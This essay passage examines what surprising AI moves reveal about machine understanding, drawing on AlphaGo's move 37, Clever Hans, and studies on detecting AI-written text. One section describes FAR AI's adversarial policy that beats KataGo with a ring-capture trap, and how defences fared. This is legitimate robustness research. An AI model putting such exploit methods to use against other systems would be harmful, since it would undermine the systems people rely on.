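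A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually answers by pushing along the line underneath, which earns territory at the edge, while the first player gets a row of stones facing the centre. Professionals normally played it against a stone on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo played on the fifth, which let him take a strip of territory one line deeper than usual. By the standards of the time, that was too much territory to give away in return for influence. Baker and Fan write that Go players usually avoid exchanges with "a definite price for uncertain profit".

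The timing was odd too. AlphaGo, playing Black, had a group of stones in the lower half of the board that seemed to need attention, but it played on the right-hand side.

### The order of the reactions

Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that somebody had entered it wrongly. This was reasonable, since a human assistant was placing AlphaGo's stones. His co-commentator said he had thought it was a mistake.

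Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply to move 37. Reporters in Seoul wrote that he left the room after the move, and a commentator guessed that he needed to wash his face. Gigaom reported instead that Lee had gone out to smoke at around move 36, as he often did under pressure, and found the stone on the board when he came back. If that is right, his absence is not evidence of shock, though the time he took to reply still is.

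Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015 and then spent months advising its developers. He too found the move strange at first. He said it took him about ten seconds to see how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he told a reporter, and he kept repeating the word "beautiful".

Lee said at the press conference that he was speechless, that he had never felt ahead, and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. According to Gigaom, he later called move 37 "creative and beautiful". He was cooler in 2024, when, according to Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he said that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm players feel in a game and played so well that it left him feeling alienated. These descriptions are easier to accept as accounts of what it was like to lose to AlphaGo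 than to combine into one view of what was going on inside it.

Most of the recorded praise dates from after AlphaGo had won the game. Fan said he changed his mind about the move in ten seconds, which would make him an exception, but he said so afterwards and was working with the team. During the game, the commentators mostly judged that the move was unfamiliar. They were well qualified to judge that because they knew what professionals play, but they could not yet tell whether the move was good.

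The strange move puzzled the professionals partly because AlphaGo had won game 1, which gave them reason to take the move seriously. If a promising amateur had played it, a professional would probably have corrected it and moved on.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a stricter standard for creativity in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. He points out that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, so a move is creative only if it is also effective. By that standard, nobody could have known on the day whether move 37 was creative. Hassabis takes its "decisive role" in the game as proof that it was, but a player can win despite a doubtful move, or with a good move that made little difference.

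Professionals later copied AlphaGo in games that mattered to them, which is better evidence than their praise. Baker and Fan describe a line in a notoriously complicated corner opening, the "Magic Sword", that most players would have rejected because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. AlphaGo often chose it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's leading professionals, then played it in a tournament and won. One win proves little about an opening, but Kim was willing to risk a result on it. The same article quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that no move is impossible to play any more, which is a remark about what professionals used to believe.

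### How AlphaGo arrived at the move

The developers first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from human games. At move 37, such a network would assign most of the probability to a few natural-looking moves.

The search combines these probabilities with the value network's estimates. It explores the game thousands of times over, starting from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of two terms. In a slightly simplified form, the total is:

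average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, it gets an estimate from the value network, which the 2016 version combined with the result of a quick simulated game. The search then uses this to update the averages for the moves that led to the position. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

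At the start, the second term dominates. If two moves have been tried equally often, one with a P of 30% gets a bonus 3,000 times as large as one with a P of 1 in 10,000. But the bonus of an untried move grows slowly as the position gets more visits, so the search may eventually try it. After that, the first term largely determines whether the search returns to the move. If the positions that follow keep getting high estimates, the search keeps trying it until it has had more tries than the moves that started with a high P.

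Move 37 must have climbed in roughly this way if the search started from the human-trained probabilities. The value network was well suited to this because, as Baker and Fan explain, it takes in all the stones on the board at once and can therefore quantify influence, which players cannot measure exactly.

Fan says in the exhibition text that AlphaGo's decisions are free of the tradition and teaching of human play. That fits later versions, which learned entirely from games against themselves. But the program that played in Seoul first learned from human games, and the figure of one in ten thousand depends on them.

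### What one in ten thousand measures

According to Gigaom, the AlphaGo team used diagnostic tools after move 37 and found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In 2016, Google likewise described the figure as the chance of the move "being played by a human". Google DeepMind now says, more vaguely, that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which a reader could easily mistake for the chance that AlphaGo would choose it, or for a measure of how brilliant the move was.

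The figure is a prediction of what strong players would do and doesn't measure the quality of the move. About 325 points on the board were empty at move 37, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked the same one about once in 325 tries, some thirty times as often as the model predicted for an expert. Most of those 325 moves were poor, and the model presumably gave a great many of them tiny probabilities too. A low figure is therefore what one would expect of a bad move, and identifying the rare good one takes other evidence.

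The exact number is also hard to check. Testing whether a model's 1-in-10,000 estimates are accurate would require collecting tens of thousands of positions in which it made such an estimate and counting how often a human played the move. This position arose only once, and the true rate among top professionals in 2016 could have been several times higher or lower, so the figure supports little more than the claim that the move was very unlikely.

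### Lee's move 78

Lee had lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when, as White, he wedged a stone between two black ones at L11, in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's position collapsed over the following moves, and Lee won. Google DeepMind gives his move the same probability as move 37, one in ten thousand, and reports that it became known as "God's Touch".

AlphaGo, playing Black, had a good answer to Lee's wedge. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion among amateurs from shortly after the match, Solomon and Kirby agree that AlphaGo should have threatened the stone from below, at L10. AlphaGo played K10 instead. Hassabis tweeted during the game that this reply, move 79, was the mistake, and that the program had only detected it at around move 87. At the press conference he put more stress on Lee's brilliance.

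Several professionals missed the answer as well. An Younggil said he had not seen L10 while commentating. Solomon checked the live broadcasts of Gu Li and Ke Jie, two of the world's best players, and found that both discussed the wedge without looking at that reply. Yet one strong amateur in the discussion wrote that his first instinct was to threaten the stone, from above and then from below. The professionals who were amazed had judged the move without finding the best defence, and because AlphaGo didn't find it either, the game seemed to prove them right.

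Lee may still have made the right choice. He was losing, and Solomon argues that the wedge was the most complicated move available and the one most likely to cause a mistake. It worked against AlphaGo and would have worked against some of the professionals watching. Move 78 meets Hassabis's standard for creativity if "effective" means effective against the opponent at the board, but not if it means effective against the best reply.

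The low probability probably did matter here, unlike for move 37. AlphaGo's search keeps its earlier analysis of replies it expects, so when one of them is played, it has already done much of the analysis. A member of the forum suggested that the search had hardly looked at a reply with a probability below one in ten thousand, and so had to start almost from nothing. If so, the low figure is evidence of where the machine had not looked. Another member's chart showed that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer. Longer thought might not have saved it, because its estimate of its chances of winning didn't fall until move 87, which suggests that the problem lay too deep for the search.

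### What later engines make of the two moves

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu that is far stronger than any human or the 2016 version of AlphaGo. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), published by the Go analysis website AI Sensei, reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move 37. A more recent KataGo network gives the move about a quarter of its total policy probability before any search. The move is therefore a natural candidate for a network that learned from its own games, even though a model of human players gave it almost no chance of being played.

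KataGo's analysis also makes move 37 look less exceptional. The move was good, and so was Lee's reply, but both players had alternatives of about the same value. KataGo's estimate of who was winning hardly changes across move 37 and the next few moves, so the analysis doesn't support Gigaom's statement that the move "lost the game for Lee Sedol" or Google DeepMind's description of it as pivotal.

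For game 4, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, playing Black after the wedge, keeps a comfortable lead. An amateur's experiment with Leela Zero, another free program, gave a less clear result. Its search never included the wedge for White in five million simulated continuations. Once the wedge was on the board, the program gave the same wrong reply as AlphaGo, even after a million simulations. But Black still won when the program played out the rest of the game against itself.

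A modern engine missed a reply that some amateurs found. How far to trust an engine's verdict depends on the kind of position. Go programs are strongest, relative to humans, where many plausible moves differ slightly in value and the consequences unfold over fifty or a hundred moves. They are weaker in sharp fights that turn on one exact sequence, where a top professional still sometimes out-calculates them. KataGo's approval of move 37 is strong evidence because there was no trick to work out, and the choice depended on whether the resulting shapes would be worth having much later. Move 78 was part of a sharp fight, so the best evidence for it is the line starting at L10, which a strong player can set up on a board and check without trusting any program.

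KataGo is also not a fully independent check on AlphaGo. It combines a policy network, a value network and a search in much the same way, so the two programs could share a bias. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026, says that Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes calls a KataGo recommendation an error in his commentaries. But Morse finds that weaker players, since engines became available, have become far too sure that a move is right once it matches KataGo's choice.

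### A trap that a beginner would see

Players now have ten years' experience of superhuman Go programs, and the wider impression that these programs understand the game is very strong. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play because the best engines can barely beat one another. But engines with similar training would also play close games if they shared a weakness that none of them exploited. Morse allows for this by specifying a perfect opponent who doesn't know what KataGo will get wrong.

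Researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could learn from millions of moves against a copy of KataGo that never changed. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, without playing good Go.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, published by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, analyses one game with the help of Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur on the team. The adversary plays poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary begins to build a small group that looks dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it whenever it needed to. KataGo surrounds this group with a chain of stones that eventually forms a ring. From move 74 the adversary works for over a hundred moves to surround the ring from outside.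 Until move 189 KataGo could save the ring with a simple move and still win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere and loses the ring, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

According to Pelrine, any human at KataGo's level would find the saving move trivial, and even someone who had played for a few months might see it. A person watching the ring sees one group whose empty neighbouring points are running out. The capture rule is the same for every shape, so a beginner who has learned it can apply it to a shape they have never seen. Wu has suggested that programs such as KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop round to connect to themselves, which are very rare in ordinary games.

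In another of the published games, KataGo's estimate of its own chances swung wildly in the moves before it lost the group:

| Move | KataGo's estimate that it would win |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |
| 273 | the adversary captures the group |

Searching more continuations helped KataGo less than one might expect. FAR AI lists five games that KataGo lost while searching a million continuations per move. Even when it searched a billion in the critical positions, it didn't find the right move.

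People can use the trick too. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, whose title has the result backwards, repeats a Financial Times report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Pelrine knew the weakness in advance, so his score measures how serious that weakness is, not how he compares with KataGo in normal play.

The defences have had mixed results. Morse says that the KataGo project trained the program on the positions it had misjudged and that the well-known attack no longer works. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the attacks they were built to stop, but none withstood a new adversary that the team trained. Both accounts can be true, because fixing a known fault doesn't show how many others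 there are. Morse expects many more. He thinks the ring became famous because people can understand it, and that most of KataGo's other faults may be too subtle for people to understand.

He also finds the exercise a little rude, because Shin Jinseo would make mistakes too if someone hunted for them, and nobody concludes that Shin doesn't understand Go. That's a fair point about mistakes in general. No one has trained against a frozen copy of a professional for millions of moves, so we don't know what such a search would find. But a professional who lost one ring of stones this way would watch for the next, which the fixed copy of KataGo could not do. The kind of error also matters, because KataGo evaluates very complicated positions better than any human, yet in these games it failed to apply the rule of capture that every player learns on the first day. What its networks had learned about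 the safety of groups was narrower than the concept a person would have needed to play so well.

That rules out reading "it grasps the game" to mean that the program has all the ideas a human master has, plus others. KataGo is still just as competent in ordinary games.

### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, placing two black stones before KataGo's first move. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives his starting lead as 18.5 points and his initial chance of winning as 99%. Such estimates poorly predict how a human will fare against an engine. Morse says that FineArt, another top program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals when it gives them the same two-stone handicap. Few people in the Go world expected Shin to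 win the match.

KataGo played under restrictions. According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. The organisers also switched off its handicap mode, in which the program plays more aggressively and assumes that its opponent calculates less than it does.

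In game 1, KataGo's first stone approached Shin's corner from unusually far away. Morse, who was watching, took this as a sign that the handicap mode was on, since stronger players who give a handicap often try to make the game weird. Shin apparently drew a similar conclusion. As Morse recalls a later interview, Shin thought the move meant that KataGo would play to exploit him rather than play the best moves. He became too cautious, then felt forced to be too aggressive, started a fight in the centre and lost. This account is second-hand, and Morse introduces it with "I think", but a Korean report, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026), also connects the heavy defeat with an unexpected early move.

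Two experts seem to have inferred the program's setup from one stone, and both were wrong. Their agreement adds little evidence, because both reasoned from the same stone and the same habit of human handicap play. Morse still can't explain the move. KataGo's search contains a small random element that could in theory have produced it, but he thinks this is astoundingly unlikely. As with the stray rook move that Kasparov's team may have puzzled over in 1997, a strong player looked for a purpose behind a move without being able to see the program's settings.

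Shin prepared differently for game 2. He chose an opening sequence that fills a whole corner, which left KataGo less of the board on which to catch up. Players who have to work the sequence out during a game can easily go wrong, but Shin had studied it with KataGo's own help and knew the right moves. KataGo cannot take into account that an opponent may have memorised a sequence. It recovered in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. In game 3 he avoided fights, gave up a little of his lead several times to keep the position simple, and won by 11.5 points.

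Shin's winning plans used facts about KataGo that anyone could check: how much a filled corner is worth to the player in the lead, and which replies the program recommends in a known sequence. In game 1, by Morse's account, he had relied on a guess about its intentions. According to the Guangzhou report, a similar guess hampers every professional who plays an engine. When the engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, the human is almost certain that it has an answer ready, and backs off. Kasparov gave up a possible draw because he trusted the machine in the same way. In game 2 Shin fought and survived. Morse says nobody had done this before, but suspects it would have been harder with KataGo's handicap mode on.

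Shin said in an interview with the newspaper Busan Ilbo, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (김, 2026), that he did not think he had beaten AI. He said an even game is still too hard for a human, even one playing at their best, but he had become convinced that the gap can narrow. This is a claim about competence under stated conditions, and the score of the match supports it.

### What a surprise is evidence of

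Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event that a model assigns probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one. Move 37 carries about 13 bits for a model of human players that gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000, but only 2 bits for the KataGo network that gives it 1 in 4. The move is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model. A professional's astonishment likewise measures how unlikely the move was under a model built from human games.

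Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he had only ever played against humans, thought the match was a casual experiment and expected to win easily. Given those expectations, any version of AlphaGo that could beat him would have surprised him, whatever was going on inside it.

Surprise also doesn't show whether a move came from a deep idea, a blunder or a software fault, since any of these can put a stone where no professional would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program's good ideas astonish the commentators in one game out of a hundred, and that its blunders do so equally often. The likelihood ratio for "good idea" against "blunder" is then 1, so the commentators' surprise doesn't change the odds. Now suppose that a stronger engine analyses these moves and approves 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the blunders. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9, which turns even odds into 9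 to 1. If the engine shares a blind spot with the program, it will approve more of the blunders, and the ratio will fall.

Move 37 passed a check of this kind, which is good evidence of AlphaGo's competence and weaker evidence about its structure. The position offered no forced sequence to calculate, so a program that judges it well must have some workable way of valuing influence, and in AlphaGo the value network most likely does this. An expert who observed only that "no human would play that" had not established either point. The ring games are a reason not to infer much more, because a network can value influence better than any professional and still fail to detect that its own stones are about to be captured.

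## Ask whether the expert could have learned to judge machines

Kasparov and the Go professionals who watched AlphaGo had spent decades learning to judge moves, but they had little chance to learn what they could infer about a machine from its moves. How much that matters depends on how experts develop sound intuitions. Two psychologists who had built their careers on opposing attitudes to expert intuition worked out a joint answer.

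### When to trust an intuition

Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan in an emergency and needed no other. Daniel Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling remained just as strong. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they found that they mostly agreed.

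Herbert Simon viewed intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up an answer from memory. A skilled intuition can therefore develop only where cues have a stable connection to whatever the expert is judging. The expert also needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit learned to detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular cases, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had learned only on adult wards would presumably have taken those cues as evidence against infection, and felt just as sure.

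Practice can also make intuitions worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he suspected. He got prompt, clear feedback that seemed to confirm a skill he didn't have. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked".

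The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because it often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than on its quality. Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in another. Auditors can be expert with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. They add that both professionals and observers struggle to tell where the skill ends.

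### A position, an engine and a language model

A grandmaster judging a chess position meets the conditions about as well as anyone can. The rules stay the same, a master has learned an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and a good opponent soon exploits a misjudgement.

When the same grandmaster judges what an engine "knows", the moves are much poorer cues, since very different causes can produce the same move. The feedback is even poorer, because the result shows who played better but not whether the engine had foreseen an attack or just happened to have its pieces in the right place. A grandmaster could play thousands of games against engines without learning whether any guess about how they work was right. Kasparov learned how Deep Blue had arrived at its 1996 pawn sacrifice only from information about its calculations.

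Chess players get better with practice at guessing what a human opponent is thinking, because other players learned from similar books and games, overlook similar things, and often explain their moves afterwards. Grandmasters can also ask what would have led them to play a certain move. This works well as long as nearly everyone who finds such a move finds it in roughly the same way. If they ask this about an engine's move, they still get an answer, and it feels no different from the correct answers they get about people, even if the engine chose the move in another way.

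Kahneman and Klein describe another way people answer questions they have no skill in. When told that a student called Julie could read fluently at four, most people guess a university grade about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. They judge her reading and report that judgment as a grade. A grandmaster asked how deeply an engine understands chess may likewise judge how well it plays and report that as depth of understanding.

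A researcher who works with language models every day gets a lot of feedback on their answers. Code runs or fails, and a sum is right or wrong. But companies replace the models every few months, so a cue that was reliable in spring may be useless by autumn. The experiments on AI-written text below give a first idea of how quickly such knowledge becomes outdated. The researcher's views about what happens inside the model are harder to correct, because further conversation rarely tests them. For example, someone who believes that a model has a rich picture of the physical world expects sensible answers about falling objects, but so does someone who believes it has absorbed many sentences about them.

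### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for four years with counting balls, number cards and carrots. Hans seemed to add, divide, read, name musical notes and know the calendar. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst helped to investigate him and wrote the full account. *Clever Hans* (1911), the English edition, also reprints the official reports.

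Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made the obvious suspicion, a circus trick, seem less likely. One of these strangers, a zoologist called Schillings, arrived as a sceptic, got correct answers from Hans himself, and was soon bringing new visitors every day. Several zoologists saw evidence that animal and human minds are alike, and educators found the teaching method convincing.

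In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men examined the horse. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a physiologist, a veterinary scientist and Carl Stumpf, who headed the university's psychological institute. Each watched a different part of von Osten's body while Hans answered. All thirteen agreed that nobody was signalling to the horse on purpose. They also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and called for a serious investigation. They did not say that Hans could think, though much of the public believed they had.

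One of the commission's tests nearly gave the answer. Schillings told Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who didn't know the number, came in and asked Hans to do some arithmetic with it. In five attempts, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The commission had an excuse for this, because in the first two attempts Schillings had mistakenly told Hans to repeat the number.

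Pfungst mainly used this kind of test in his work that autumn. He put up a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard and alternated questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. Because he alternated them, nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

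| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Next, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been misleading, because in about a third of them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Observers who counted those trials as blind had concluded that he didn't need to see anyone.

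Pfungst discovered that Hans was watching the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this, and at first neither did Pfungst when he asked the questions himself. He then made the movements deliberately. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't straighten up until 14, Hans tapped 14. All 26 trials of this sort went the same way.

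The discovery also explained some of the behaviour that had looked most like thought. If the questioner raised their head slightly late, Hans's hoof wavered on its way back, as if he doubted his answer. If the questioner raised it later still, Hans started an extra tap and stopped in mid-air, as if he had caught a mistake. His admirers had taken these movements as signs of his mental powers.

Many of the people Hans convinced had relevant expertise. The circus manager knew the signals trainers use with animals, and he was apparently right that nobody was using them. But in the ordinary demonstrations, a correct answer was about as likely if Hans was watching the questioner as if he was calculating, so thousands of correct answers hardly changed the odds between the two explanations. When the questioner didn't know the answer, a horse that could calculate would still have been right most of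 the time, unlike a horse that watched people. A few dozen of those trials settled the matter, and anyone could have run them without knowing much about horses.

Von Osten had more practice with Hans than anyone, and immediate feedback on every question, but his feedback was as wicked as the typhoid doctor's. He believed that Hans could hear questions von Osten said only in his mind. To prove it, he covered the horse's ears or held a card in front of his own mouth, and Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong. Without these barriers, Hans got all 28 right. When Pfungst repeated the tests, he got correct answers with the sound blocked, and even when he didn't put the question to Hans in any form. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's own expectations had influenced him, which presumably affected how he moved.

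A chess engine receives only moves from its opponent, whereas a language model receives every word its user types. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) describe the "mirror hypothesis" of Terrence Sejnowski, who argues that a chatbot matches the tone, style and content of what people write to it, so part of the intelligence they see is their own. An expert who asks a chatbot expert questions may therefore get a more impressive conversation than a novice would, with some of the difference coming from the expert.

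Knowing the mechanism did not always prevent the impression. After Schillings explained the head movements to visitors, many went back to the courtyard, watched closely, and reported that they saw none. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with ELIZA even though she worked for the man who had written it. Her request doesn't prove that she thought it understood her, but it suggests that people can feel they are in a private conversation while knowing that the other party is a short program. So when researchers report that they know exactly how language models work and still felt that something was there, their knowledge does little to make the feeling stronger evidence.

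### Telling a person from a program

Researchers can measure how well people tell humans from machines because they know which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges mistook it for the person 73% of the time, so they did worse than they would have by guessing at random.

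Eisma and colleagues ran a similar test with people who had a relevant skill. They recruited 24 chess players, mostly of ordinary club strength, who each played eight five-minute games against unseen opponents, two against each of four kinds. One kind was a fairly weak human player. Another was Maia, a neural network trained on millions of amateur games to predict the move a person would play. The other two were versions of the engine Stockfish, one at full strength and one at a low setting that makes it choose inferior moves now and then. Every opponent replied after about ten seconds, so players couldn't use timing to tell them apart.

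| Opponent | Judged human | Judged engine |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 14 |
| Maia | 33 | 15 |
| Stockfish, weakened | 18 | 30 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 36 |

These counts let us calculate likelihood ratios from data instead of invented figures. Players were 2.8 times as likely to say "human" when facing the human as when facing full-strength Stockfish, and 1.9 times as likely as when facing the weakened version. For the human compared with Maia, the ratio was only 1.03. The same players' verdicts were therefore useful evidence about Stockfish but almost no evidence about Maia, even though the players were about equally confident in all four cases.

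The stronger players tended to be better at recognising full-strength Stockfish, but they were also fooled more often by Maia. Neither correlation was statistically significant with so few players, so this is only weak evidence. Eisma and colleagues suggest that the stronger players were better at recognising humanlike moves and didn't realise that an engine could produce them. Kasparov's reasoning in 1997 also overlooked that possibility.

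The players' explanations point to the same problem. Some took a blunder as proof of a human, reasoning that engines don't blunder, while others took it as proof of an engine pretending to be weak. They were skilled enough at chess to see that the move was bad, but they had to come up with their own theory of who makes bad moves.

The experiment probably overstates how well the players could recognise a machine's style. The human opponent was weaker than most of them, and full-strength Stockfish is far stronger than any human, so guessing "engine" whenever they were losing badly would have worked quite well. The players also had little practice, typically playing people several times a week or so and engines only a few times a year.

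### Practised readers of AI text

People with the right kind of experience can do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. Every human article was paired with an AI-written one that had the same title and subtitle, so the freelancers couldn't use the topic to tell them apart.

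Four of the readers never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Five others often used the models for writing or editing. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93% of the AI ones and mislabeled 3 or 4% of the human ones. A verdict of "AI" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 from the inexperienced group and more than 20 from the experienced group. Yet the two groups' average confidence was similar, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5.

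The experienced readers got no feedback during the study, but they had presumably received it earlier at work, since anyone who asks a chatbot for a draft and edits it knows a machine wrote it. They had noticed that models overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" and often ended articles on vague optimism. The inexperienced readers relied on the wrong cues. They distrusted any rare or fancy word and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

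The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five rounds. The rounds included models that some of the readers had never used, paraphrased articles, and texts from OpenAI's o1-pro that the researchers had tried to make more human. So a new model need not make practical knowledge useless, though it did for one of the five. This reader had caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but caught 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. Another reader, who had no experience with Anthropic's Claude, wrongly judged 30% of the human-written articles to be AI-generated in the round that used it. Neither could have known by introspection that their judgments had become unreliable.

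Russell and colleagues had found one outstanding reader by chance and then looked for people with a similar background, so the five are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. Other kinds of expertise seem to help much less. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at telling who had written research abstracts. The reviewers knew the subject of the abstracts, but not necessarily how language models write about it. The paper also lists several studies with similar results for the general public.

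Untrained readers are still bad at telling machine-written text from human-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts and rated the human-written and machine-written ones almost identically. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, as tired readers began to call everything fake. Participants made only about two judgements each on average, so this pattern must come from the few who judged many texts.

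The biggest change by late 2026 is that software has become very good at the task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used a simple prompt to ask 72 language models whether a person or an AI had written a given document. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on the wording rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human authors.

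These results show that AI-written text still contains many reliable cues, so untrained readers fail because they lack practice. They also make the practised reader's verdict less necessary, since an outsider can now check where a text came from for a few cents. But a detector only identifies the author, and even one that recognises Claude's prose every time doesn't show whether Claude represents what the prose is about.

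### From one answer to the next

Anyone who forms an opinion of a language model by trying it out is also making a prediction about answers they haven't seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these predictions. Members of the public estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

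Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, reasonably, since a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But some of the inferences they did make worked for people and not for the models. For example, Meta's Llama-2 70B was given a description of footballers swapping positions and correctly said where Claire ended up. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question about Alice. A person who can follow one player through the swaps can nearly always follow another, but the model got the question about Alice wrong.

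To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey answers to estimate what people would expect, and scored those expectations against what each model actually did. For a single question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's estimated belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.57 after rescaling. With α at 99, which suits someone who will rely on a model only when 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, because it had answered so many questions well that people also expected it to be right on questions it got wrong.

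The gap at those high stakes was small, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best-scoring model, a much weaker one called Alpaca. The study also used one previous answer at a time, lay respondents, and models now several generations old. A new study would be needed to show whether people read current models any better. Still, other experiments have found the same habit. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux, whose subjects assumed that what is hard for a person is hard for a language model.

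Scientists can have useful intuitions about where a model will fail in their own field. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models did better on the questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible, whereas the models' stated confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the experts' ratings were useful because they were judging the question, which they know well, rather than the machine.

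### What builders learn from logs and interventions

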